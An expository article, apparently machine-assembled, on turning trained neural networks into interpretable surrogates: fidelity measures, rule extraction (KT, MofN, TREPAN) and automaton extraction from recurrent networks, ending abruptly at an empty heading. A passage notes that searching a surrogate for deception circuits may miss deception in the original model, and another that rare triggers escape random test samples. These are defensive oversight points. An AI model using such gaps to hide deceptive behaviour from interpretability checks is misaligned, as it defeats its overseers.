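# Converting trained neural networks into interpretable surrogate models

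## What a surrogate model is and how its fidelity is measured

A surrogate model is a simpler, human-readable model built from a trained neural network. It can be a decision tree, a list of rules, a formula, a finite automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as its input arrives), an additive model that sums one curve per input variable, or a network with most of its connections removed. Some people build a surrogate to explain the network, and others build one to replace it. In both cases the surrogate has to match the network in some respect. The match is usually measured by fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs follow the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. It is easy to read too much into a high fidelity score, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in working out what can be concluded from one.

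### Inside a trained network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard description, in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers $a$ by a matrix $W$, adds a list $b$ and applies a fixed non-linear function $g$, so its output is $g(Wa + b)$. The entries of $W$ are the weights and those of $b$ are the biases. Training sets both, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, which depend on the input.

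The most common choice of $g$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $\max(0, x)$. A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −3 computes $\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2 - 3)$. Its output is zero until $2x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by more than 3, then rises linearly. If every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, the network is fully connected, or dense. A network is sparse if most of its weights are zero.

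Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures error on the training examples. For a classifier, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.5 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how strongly to link to each earlier token, then mixes in their contents according to those strengths. The strengths depend on the input, so they are activations and not weights in the sense above. The MLP is a small dense network that processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*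 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes how both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute a probability for every possible next token, and training lowers the cross-entropy on the token that came next in the real text.

### Why a dense network is hard to read

The owner of such a network can print every weight, but the weights explain very little. A ReLU network is a collection of linear formulas, one for each pattern of units switched on and off. In principle somebody could write them all down, but 50 units allow up to $2^{50}$ patterns, about a thousand trillion. Far fewer occur in practice, but still too many for a person to read.

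Examining the units one by one doesn't help much either, because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that a single unit responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven, since polysemantic units can also arise in networks that have more dimensions than they need.

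### Surrogates, students and circuits

One way to build a surrogate without examining the network's internals is to send the network queries, which are inputs chosen to learn from the outputs, and fit a simple model to the results. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, instead of on the original labels. A teacher's outputs often give more information than a label because they include how close the decision was. In the version that Jagielski and colleagues describe, the trainer raises each of the teacher's probabilities to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a setting called the temperature, and rescales them to sum to one. With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, which gives the less likely class more weight in training. The student may be another opaque network, so it counts as a surrogate in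 the sense used here only if people can follow how it works.

The other way starts from the network's internals. In an ablation experiment, researchers switch off part of the network, by setting its activations to zero or to their average value, and see how the output changes. They use ablation to look for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is supposed to be responsible for one behaviour. Ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, which shows that the circuit is necessary, and ablating everything else should leave the behaviour intact, which shows that it is sufficient. Real circuits seldom pass both tests while staying small; Barez and colleagues say they usually account for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. A circuit run with the rest of the network switched off is itself a surrogate for that behaviour.

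Surrogates also differ in scope. A global surrogate approximates the network on all inputs, while a local one approximates it only near a single input. For example, a linear formula might describe very well how a credit model treats applicants who resemble one particular applicant, but be useless for everyone else. *ExplainReduce* (2025) presents a method that connects the two kinds by selecting a small set from many local models and using it as a global explanation.

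### Explaining a network and replacing it

This work began with rule extraction, where researchers tended to score a surrogate on both fidelity and accuracy, which is how often a model's outputs match the true answers. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that the two measures conflict when the network gets an input wrong. The surrogate can copy the mistake, which raises fidelity and lowers accuracy, or give the right answer, which does the reverse. Zhou proposed separating rule extraction *using* neural networks from rule extraction *for* neural networks, and dropping one of the two measures in each case.

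Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, restates the distinction for current methods. Someone who wants to replace the network should care about accuracy. The network is then a source of extra training data or richer labels, and fidelity to it has no value of its own. There is some reason to hope that a readable replacement exists, because on many tasks quite different models reach nearly the same accuracy. Vidal and Ferry (2026) discuss this pattern, known as the Rashomon effect, in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Someone who wants to explain the network will go on using it and needs fidelity above all. A surrogate more accurate than the network is then a problem, because it hides the faults that the explanation was supposed to reveal.

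Bewley holds that no coherent halfway point exists between these aims. That seems right about what to optimise, but it is too strict about what to report, because comparing an explanatory surrogate's accuracy with the network's gives some information about where the two disagree, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Fidelity as a number

For a classifier $f$ and a surrogate $s$, fidelity is the probability that the two give the same label to an input $x$ drawn from a distribution $D$:

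$$F_D(s, f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(x) = f(x)\,]$$

Accuracy has the same form, with the true answer $y$ in place of $f(x)$. Researchers estimate both on a test set, as Craven and Shavlik did for TREPAN, their method for extracting decision trees, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Fidelity depends on the population of inputs, denoted by the subscript $D$, so a score means little unless that population is stated.

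A surrogate's fidelity does not determine its accuracy. Suppose that a network sorts inputs into two classes with 90% accuracy, and that a surrogate has 95% fidelity to it on the same inputs. The two disagree on 5% of inputs, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right each time they disagree. If all the disagreements fall on inputs that the network gets right, the surrogate's accuracy is 85%. If they all fall on the network's mistakes, its accuracy is 95%, which is half the network's error rate. If they are spread evenly over all inputs, the surrogate loses 4.5 points and gains 0.5, which gives 86%. Similar accuracy does not imply high fidelity either. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate may make their mistakes on entirely separate inputs, and then they agree only 80% of the time.

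Average fidelity can also hide a surrogate's failure to reproduce an entire behaviour. Suppose a network behaves unusually on 1% of test inputs. A surrogate that matches the network on all the other inputs but never reproduces the unusual behaviour has 99% fidelity overall and zero fidelity on that 1%. Measuring fidelity separately on those inputs would expose the failure, but this requires already knowing about the behaviour, which the surrogate was often meant to reveal.

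The test set may contain no examples of rarer behaviours. If a trigger occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a random sample of 10,000 misses it about 37% of the time. Jagielski and colleagues describe an extreme case, a family of small two-layer networks whose output is nonzero on such a small share of possible inputs that the number of queries needed to find one grows exponentially with the network's width.

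Fidelity is harder to measure when the model acts in a world instead of labelling a fixed list. Bewley cites experiments in which decision trees imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. Each action affects what the driver meets next, so a small disagreement can lead the surrogate into situations that the original policy seldom reached. Fidelity over the situations that the original policy encounters is therefore a different quantity from fidelity over those that the surrogate encounters.

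### Versions for quantities and for text

When the output is a quantity such as a price, exact agreement is too much to ask, and researchers use the coefficient of determination, $R^2$. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines it for a network $f$ and a linear surrogate $g$ as

$$R^2(f, g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always guessing the network's average output. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs. Its $R^2$ against the true costs was 0.87, compared with 0.78 for ordinary linear regression on the same data. The linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92, but its $R^2$ against the true costs was only 0.67.

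Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to the part of its function that a linear surrogate could not capture. This explains the gap between the surrogate and the network, but not the gap between the surrogate and the plain regression, since both are linear. The second gap probably arises because the surrogate was fitted to the network's predictions, including their errors, while the regression was fitted to the true costs. This is one small dataset, but the mechanism is general, so a surrogate intended for deployment needs to be compared with a model of the same form fitted directly to the data.

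Some authors compute fidelity as an average error, so lower is better. *ExplainReduce* uses this convention, which it calls somewhat paradoxical. Before comparing scores from different papers, readers need to check whether higher or lower is better in each.

A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token. Counting how often two models share a likeliest token is crude, since it treats a probability of 51% and one of 99% as the same. The finer measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

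$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_f \,\|\, p_s) = \sum_t p_f(t)\,\log\frac{p_f(t)}{p_s(t)}$$

where $p_f(t)$ and $p_s(t)$ are the probabilities that network and surrogate give to token $t$. Researchers average it over many stretches of text. It equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities coincide.

Many papers instead report the difference in loss, which is how much worse the surrogate predicts real text than the network does. Both measures average the logarithm of $p_f(t)/p_s(t)$, but the KL divergence weights tokens by the network's own probabilities, while the loss difference uses the token that came next in the text. The loss difference therefore compares the two models' accuracy. It can be zero, or even favour the surrogate, when the models assign quite different probabilities throughout, because the surrogate's better predictions in some places can offset its worse predictions in others.

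A further variant rescales the loss. When researchers swap part of a network for a more readable stand-in, they often report loss recovery, which Barez and colleagues write as

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{surrogate}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

with the order of the terms reversed here, which leaves the value unchanged. A score of 1 means that the stand-in costs nothing, and 0 means that it does no better than ablating the part. The choice of ablation can flatter the result. Say the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the stand-in is 3.5, and the loss with the part switched off is 8.0. Loss recovery is then 90%. Had a gentler ablation raised the loss only to 4.0, the same stand-in would score 50%.

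### Three questions to ask of a surrogate

All these formulas compare outputs on a chosen set of inputs, which leaves three separate questions. The first is whether the surrogate agrees with the network on fresh examples from the same source as those used to build it. The second is whether it still agrees off distribution, on inputs unlike those used to build or test it. The third is its mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which it reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the network.

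A surrogate can match a network on familiar inputs and still fail on new ones. The functions $\max(0, x)$ and $x$ are identical for every positive number, so a surrogate that returned $x$ would have perfect fidelity to a ReLU unit on any amount of positive data. At −5, however, the ReLU unit gives 0 and the surrogate gives −5. Simplified models of real networks can fail in the same way. In a housing-price experiment by Eshbaugh, fidelity dropped from about 0.65 to 0.289 on homes in the poorest tenth of areas, which the training data had left out.

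A surrogate could match a network on every possible input and still compute its outputs by different steps. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, and another can compute $n(n+1)/2$. Their outputs are always the same, but a description of the loop would be false of the formula. Two networks can also differ internally, though less drastically, and behave identically. Jagielski and colleagues note that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, doesn't change the network's behaviour. Mechanistic faithfulness therefore has to mean that the intermediate quantities correspond, not that the weights are identical. The way to test this is to intervene on both models, by altering a quantity inside the network and its counterpart in the surrogate, and compare the results.

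Whether a surrogate computes its outputs the same way as the original model hardly matters if the surrogate will replace the original, but it can be decisive for a safety claim. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who search an interpretable surrogate for circuits that produce deception and find none. If the original model computes its outputs differently, that finding applies only to the surrogate.

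Some measurements suggest how much more closely models can agree on answers than on the reasons for them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. Across pairs of models, one model's confidence accounted for a median of 0.718 of the variation in the other's. When they deleted sentences from the prompts one at a time and compared how far each deletion moved each model's answer, the median fell to 0.451. Part of the gap arises because the first figure pools questions with different correct answers. The gap narrows when the comparison holds the correct answer fixed, and reverses on questions that both models get right. The surrogates in this study are existing open models that stand in for closed ones and were not made by copying them, so the figures do not carry over directly to surrogates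 built from a network.

In the same study, attention patterns matched very closely among the open models (a median of 0.904), but one model's attention accounted for almost none of the variation in another's response to deletions (a median of 0.005). Internal resemblance is evidence only if the quantity being compared drives the output.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate, and defines the task of finding one by the questions it must answer, the forms it may take and how its error is measured. The paper argues that for many common tasks of this kind, several incompatible explanations score equally well, and that some methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. As a safeguard, it proposes running the same method on a randomised network and checking whether the trained network's explanation scores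 better.

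## Rules and decision trees from small networks, 1988 to 1999

Researchers began extracting surrogates from neural networks in the late 1980s, when a typical network had a few dozen units and one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the outputs). People could already check expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules, by going through the rules one at a time. In rule extraction, researchers tried to get the same kind of rules from a trained network.

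### Reading rules off a unit

A unit might have three inputs, each 0 or 1, with a weight of 4 on each input and a bias of −6. When $k$ inputs are 1, the unit's sum is $4k - 6$, so the possible sums are −6, −2, 2 and 6. If the unit switches on when the sum is positive, at least two inputs must be 1.

A search can recover this from the weights alone. One input is not enough to turn the unit on, because 4 does not exceed 6, but any two are enough, because 8 does. The search therefore produces three rules: the unit is on if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on, if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are on, or if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are on. Fu's KT algorithm (1991) runs this kind of search on every hidden and output unit, then chains the rules together. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, wrote their own version, SUBSET, as a baseline for a better method.

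The number of rules to search grows quickly with the number of inputs. A rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out, so $n$ inputs give $3^n$ possible rules. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains that the signs of the weights reduce this to $2^n$, since an input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards being on. For 20 inputs, this cuts the number of rules from about 3.5 billion to about a million.

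The search also treats every unit as fully on or fully off. Units of the period usually passed their sum $z$ through the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives values between 0 and 1. With exactly two inputs on, the example unit outputs 0.88. Suppose a later unit has a bias of −14 and receives three such outputs, each with a weight of 5. If each output were 1, the later unit's sum would be 1 and it would switch on. At 0.88 each, the sum is about −0.8 and it stays off. The chained rules therefore wrongly predict that the later unit is on, even though each rule describes its own unit reasonably well.

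Saito and Nakano (1988) avoided this problem by skipping the hidden units. They tested combinations of inputs on a medical diagnosis network and wrote rules that linked symptoms directly to diagnoses. They allowed at most four conditions per rule but still extracted more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs, according to Towell and Shavlik. Craven adds that such limits can make the search accept false rules. If a diagnosis requires three symptoms to be absent and the search allows only two absences, it may accept a rule that leaves out the third.

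A safer test works with ranges of values. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 in the example unit and $x_3$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the sum lies between 2 and 6, so the rule holds whatever $x_3$ is. Gallant passed such intervals forward through whole networks, and in 1995 Thrun published a stronger version, validity interval analysis, which uses linear programming to narrow the ranges in both directions. According to Craven, these methods accept only valid rules but can miss some, because they treat the hidden units in a layer as independent. For example, if one hidden unit outputs $h$ and another $1 - h$, their total is always 1, but an interval calculation that ignores the connection allows anything from 0 to 2.

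### M-of-n rules

Rule sets were often so long because their rules were conjunctive, meaning that all of a rule's conditions had to hold. An m-of-n rule holds when at least $m$ of its $n$ conditions do. One such rule, that at least two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are on, can replace the three rules for the example unit. Expressing an m-of-n rule in conjunctive form takes a separate rule for every choice of $m$ conditions, so a 5-of-10 rule becomes $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ rules and a 10-of-20 rule becomes 184,756.

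Towell and Shavlik designed their method, MofN, to find these rules directly. It groups the links into each unit by weight and gives every link in a group the group's average weight. Next it removes groups that don't affect whether the unit switches on, and retrains only the biases to correct the errors these changes introduce. Finally it rewrites each unit as a rule and simplifies the rule where it can. In their example, a unit has four links with weight 1.1 and three with weight 6.1. One large link plus all four small ones gives 10.5, and two large links alone give 12.2. If the unit's threshold lies between those figures, the small links never matter and the rule is 2-of-3.

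MofN needs a network whose units had known meanings before training. A companion program, KBANN, builds such a network from an expert's approximate rules, with a unit for each concept, and training then adjusts the weights. The extracted rules reuse the expert's labels, which assumes that the units still mean the same thing after training. Towell and Shavlik list the need for this kind of network among the method's limitations.

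Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on promoters, stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene. SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The MofN rule set that they print, extracted from a network of about 3,000 links, has nine rules, some of which still contain numerical weights. The rule set's accuracy on new examples did not differ significantly from the network's.

The fidelity figures, measured on training examples, are more mixed. On a second DNA task, finding the boundaries where cells cut surplus material out of a gene's copy, the MofN rules matched the network on 93% of examples. They matched it on 95% of the examples the network got right, but on only 31% of those it got wrong. On promoters the two figures were 98% and 10%. The low figures rest on few cases, because a network makes few mistakes on its own training data, but the pattern is the same on both tasks. Someone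 using the rules to look for the network's faults would therefore find few of them. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data, which would explain why the rules sometimes beat the network on new examples.

### Decompositional and pedagogical methods

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the standard classification of rule-extraction methods. Decompositional methods, such as KT and MofN, extract rules from individual units and combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and describe only how its outputs depend on its inputs. Eclectic methods use both approaches, for instance by taking the weights as a guide to which inputs matter and then querying the network about those inputs. Methods that extract finite automata from recurrent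 networks, which feed their activations back in at the next step, don't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

The survey calls this dimension translucency, meaning how far a method looks inside the network. *Understanding the data*, an online guide to rule extraction, lists it alongside the kinds of rules a method can express, the computation it takes, whether the network needs special training, and the quality of the rules. Quality covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if networks from different training runs on the same task yield rules that classify new examples alike.

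None of these criteria measures mechanistic faithfulness. A decompositional method derives its rules from the network's own units, but the rules are mechanistically faithful only if those units behave like switches. Craven objects that hidden units often take intermediate values, and that a concept may be spread over many units, so a rule for any one of them means little. A pedagogical method avoids these difficulties because its rules are not meant to describe the network's internal steps.

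### TREPAN

TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method of the decade, extracts a decision tree. Each internal node tests the input and sends it down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as a learning problem, with the network as an oracle that can label any input on request. They had already used this approach to extract rules in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994).

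TREPAN first relabels the training examples with the network's outputs, then grows a tree from a single leaf, one split at a time. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as the tree deepens, because each split divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating random inputs and labelling them with the network, so that in the 1996 experiments it had at least 1,000 labelled inputs for every split. The generated inputs must satisfy all the tests on the path to the node. For example, if inputs reach a node only when $x_1$ is on and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is on, TREPAN generates only inputs that meet both conditions.

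To choose a split, Trepan first finds the single test that best separates the network's classes. It then tries adding conditions to make an m-of-n test, either keeping $m$ fixed or raising it by one, and keeps a change if it improves the separation. For example, 2-of-{a, b} can become 2-of-{a, b, c} or 3-of-{a, b, c}. A feature may not appear in two such tests on the same path, because finding an input that satisfies every test on the path could then be a hard logic problem.

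The next node to expand is the one with the highest value of

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node $N$, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. Suppose that 40% of inputs reach node A, where fidelity is 95%, and 10% reach node B, where it is 70%. A scores $0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.02$ and B scores $0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.03$, so TREPAN expands B. The score is the share of all inputs on which the tree would gain agreement if the node became perfect, which here is 3% for B and 2% for A.

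A node stays a leaf if the network almost certainly gives the same class to nearly everything that reaches it. TREPAN queries the network until it returns a second class or has given the same class enough times. Craven gives the number of queries required as $z^2(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of exceptions to tolerate and $z$ depends on the confidence wanted. The 1996 experiments used 5% exceptions and 95% confidence, which makes $z$ 1.645 and requires 52 queries. That many queries would miss a behaviour that affects 1% of the inputs at a node about 59% of the time. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a size limit set by the user.

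### How well the trees matched

Craven and Shavlik extracted trees of at most 15 internal nodes from networks trained on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising protein-coding regions of DNA, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They compared the trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data.

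| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, significantly so on all but promoters, but less accurate than the networks. On protein coding they were also much smaller, averaging 10 internal nodes against 155 for C4.5.

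Because each task has only two classes, these figures can also be used to estimate how many of the networks' mistakes the trees failed to reproduce. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of examples, and the tree was 3 points less accurate, so it must have been wrong on about 8.7% of examples where the network was right, and right on about 5.7% where the network was wrong. The network was wrong on only 9.4% of examples, so the tree failed to reproduce about 60% of its mistakes. The same calculation gives about 42% for protein coding, 17% for voting and 10% for heart disease. A doctor could have learned a good deal about where the network went wrong from the heart disease tree, much more than a biologist could have learned from the promoter tree.

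Craven later ran a fuller version on six tasks, with trees of up to 31 internal nodes, and got fidelities between 89.1% and 96.8%. Node counts could be a misleading measure of readability. The promoter trees had fewer than 12 internal nodes on average but mentioned features 105 times, because their m-of-n tests were long. C4.5's trees for the same task mentioned features 7 times and were only 2.4 percentage points less accurate. On one task, predicting which syllables to stress in English words, an improved program that learned m-of-n trees directly from the data was significantly more accurate than TREPAN.

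### Queries unlike real inputs

TREPAN draws each feature's value from that feature's marginal distribution in the training data, ignoring how features vary together. Suppose half the people in a dataset are children, and all the adults but none of the children hold driving licences. With independent draws, a quarter of the queries would describe children with licences and another quarter adults without them. The tree would then use some of its limited number of splits on combinations that never occur in the data.

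Craven measured the effect of the queries by removing them and growing trees from the training examples alone. Fidelity clearly fell on three of the six tasks and changed little on two. On the sixth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, it rose considerably. Craven attributes this rise to the many dependencies among the features in that task, which made the independent draws misleading. The full version of TREPAN re-estimates the distributions at individual nodes to capture some of these dependencies, but this made almost no difference. Drawing values uniformly, regardless of how common they are, was worse on three tasks and especially bad on the telephone one.

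Both publications report fidelity on held-out test examples from the same data. Craven wanted the score to reflect how often inputs occur in practice, so the score does not measure fidelity on the unrealistic input combinations used to build the tree.

Craven extracted a tree with four internal nodes from a network that controlled lifts in a simulated building, using data from a period when passengers only travelled down. The tree chose the same action as the network in 89.4% of situations with that traffic, and in 90.8% and 91.9% with two mixtures of up and down traffic. Most disagreements occurred where the network's ratings for stopping and continuing were about equal. These results are encouraging, but the test situations all came from runs in which the network, not the tree, controlled the lifts.

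### The difficulty of finding minimal rules

Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, showed that finding the shortest rule set that reproduces a network exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the network grows. Extracting rules directly from data is also NP-hard in many cases, so the network is not the only source of the difficulty.

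Finding the smallest set of rules for when a network's output is on is NP-hard. Threshold units can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a network can encode any logical formula without being much larger than the formula. If no combination of inputs makes the formula true, the smallest rule set is empty. A fast method for finding the smallest rule set could therefore also be used to determine whether any given formula can be true, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

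Even the smallest set of rules may be too long to read. A network with 20 hidden units can compute whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are on, but conjunctive rules for the same function need a separate rule for each of 524,288 input patterns. Networks trained on real data may be much easier to convert than such worst cases. TREPAN avoids this problem by building an approximate tree of limited size, which is not guaranteed to be the best tree of that size.

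Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, asks whether extracted rules hold for the network, are free of contradictions, and determine an output for every input. A decision tree always meets the last two conditions because each input reaches exactly one leaf. It is much harder to establish that the tree agrees with the network on every input. Suppose that a network encodes a formula with 50 variables that is true for just one of the $2^{50}$ possible settings. A single-leaf tree that always outputs "false" would match the network on practically any random sample, and finding the exception could require solving the formula.

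## Finite automata from the hidden states of recurrent networks, 1991 to 2005

The rules and trees of the 1990s mostly described networks with a fixed number of input features. A recurrent network can process sequences of any length because it feeds its hidden activations back in at each step, so a readable description of it has to include what it retains from earlier symbols. From about 1991, researchers tried to provide such descriptions by extracting finite automata.

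### Automata and recurrent networks

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has an alphabet of symbols, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. A language, meaning a set of strings, is regular if some DFA accepts exactly those strings.

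For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can recognise strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. It starts in "even", which is also the accepting state. Each a switches the state and each b leaves it unchanged. The string abab takes the automaton through odd, odd, even and even, so the automaton accepts the string.

A recurrent network's state is a list of activations instead of one item from a finite set. Much of the early work used second-order networks, in which each weight multiplies the product of a hidden activation and an input. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update as

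$$S_i^{(t+1)} = g\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, S_j^{(t)} I_k^{(t)}\Big)$$

where $S_j^{(t)}$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$ after $t$ symbols, $I_k^{(t)}$ is 1 if the next symbol is the $k$th in the alphabet and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is a function such as the logistic. Only one input is on at a time, so each symbol effectively selects its own weight matrix, much as it selects a column of a DFA's transition table. The network accepts a string if one chosen hidden unit ends above 0.5. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a thesis that includes a review first published in 2005, defines the two kinds of machine in parallel. The definitions match item by item, except that the automaton has finite sets where the network has lists of real numbers.

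A toy network with one hidden unit $s$ can handle the even-a's language, at least for short strings. It starts at $s = 1$, and each symbol has its own weight and bias:

$$\text{a: } s \to g(1.6 - 3s) \qquad \text{b: } s \to g(3s - 1.4)$$

Reading an "a" switches the value between high and low, and reading a "b" leaves it roughly unchanged. This network correctly classifies every string of up to five symbols.

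### Dividing the hidden states into cells

Giles, Miller and colleagues introduced the most widely used extraction method in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992). A trained network's hidden states tend to form clusters, which might correspond to the states of an automaton. To find these clusters, the method divides each hidden unit's range into $q$ equal intervals, which gives $q^N$ cells for $N$ units.

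The search starts from the network's initial hidden state. It feeds in each symbol and records which cell the next hidden state falls in. A new cell becomes a new state of the automaton, and the search continues from the exact hidden state that first reached it. If the search has visited the cell before, it records the transition and follows that path no further. It ends when every state has a transition for every symbol. With $q = 4$, the toy network gives four states:

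| State | Cell | First hidden state | After a | After b | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 (state 2) | 0.83 (state 1) | yes |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 (state 3) | 0.31 (state 4) | no |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.36 (state 4) | 0.69 (state 3) | yes |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.66 (state 3) | 0.38 (state 4) | no |

The last step is minimisation, which merges two states if every continuation of the string leads to the same result from both. States 1 and 3 both accept, and from either one an a leads to a rejecting state and a b to an accepting one. States 2 and 4 are equivalent too. Merging each pair leaves the two-state automaton for an even number of a's. Every DFA has a unique smallest equivalent, so automata extracted with different grids are often identical after minimisation.

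To choose among the automata extracted at different values of $q$, Omlin and Giles start at $q = 2$ and increase it until the automaton classifies all the training strings correctly. If the network has learned those strings perfectly, the chosen automaton has perfect fidelity on them. The training strings are short, however, so this is little evidence of fidelity on long ones.

### Tests on the Tomita grammars and random languages

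The usual test problems were the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages of 0s and 1s that Tomita published in 1982. The fourth contains all strings without three 0s in a row, and its smallest DFA has four states. In the companion paper *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted automata from a network with four hidden units while it was learning this language. The number of states after minimisation rose, fell, and settled at four for every $q$ they tried. This is fairly good evidence that the four states were not a product of the grid.

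The same authors trained networks on a randomly generated language whose smallest DFA has ten states, and three of the four training runs succeeded. The correct automaton appeared at $q = 2$ for one network and at $q = 2$, 3 and 4 for another. The other automata were all different, and most had more than 100 states. The networks all misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1% of them, while the correct automaton makes no mistakes at any length.

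Omlin and Giles ran a larger comparison on a random ten-state language, training 25 networks with eight hidden units for each training set size. They compared the networks' average error rates with those of the chosen automata and of the other automata that fitted the training strings.

| Training strings | Test strings | Networks | Chosen automata | Other automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
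| 1,000 | 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | up to 15 symbols | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | 1,000 symbols | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 50 | 1,000 symbols | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The rate at which two classifiers disagree is at least the difference between their error rates. With 1,000 training strings, the networks and the chosen automata therefore disagreed on about 4.6% of the longest strings, and the automata reproduced almost none of the networks' mistakes. With 50 training strings, the networks and automata disagreed on at least 18.5% of the longest strings.

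Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, returned to the Tomita grammars and again found that the extracted rules sometimes outperformed the networks. But networks don't always get worse on long strings. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, trained networks on short strings, and these networks often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000.

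### How an automaton can outperform its network

The toy network makes its first mistake on a string of six symbols. After an a, its hidden state is 0.20, and five b's move it to 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.51. The network therefore accepts abbbbb, although the string has only one a. The extracted automaton correctly rejects the string.

The automaton gets this right because the extraction left out the drift. When the hidden state moved from 0.31 to 0.38, it stayed in the same cell, so the search recorded a loop and stopped. Further b's therefore make no difference in the automaton. With 50 cells, each b would move a rejecting state up by at least one cell until it passed 0.5, and the extracted automaton would eventually accept, as the network does. The coarse grid therefore classifies the language better than the fine grid but describes the network less accurately.

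The coarse automaton is therefore the better replacement for the network, but as an explanation it has the same weakness as the MofN rules. Barez and colleagues include this work in the early history of mechanistic interpretability and compare it to the discovery of circuits in language models. The comparison is reasonable in that the method uses the network's hidden states, but this doesn't guarantee mechanistic faithfulness.

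### Kolen's objection

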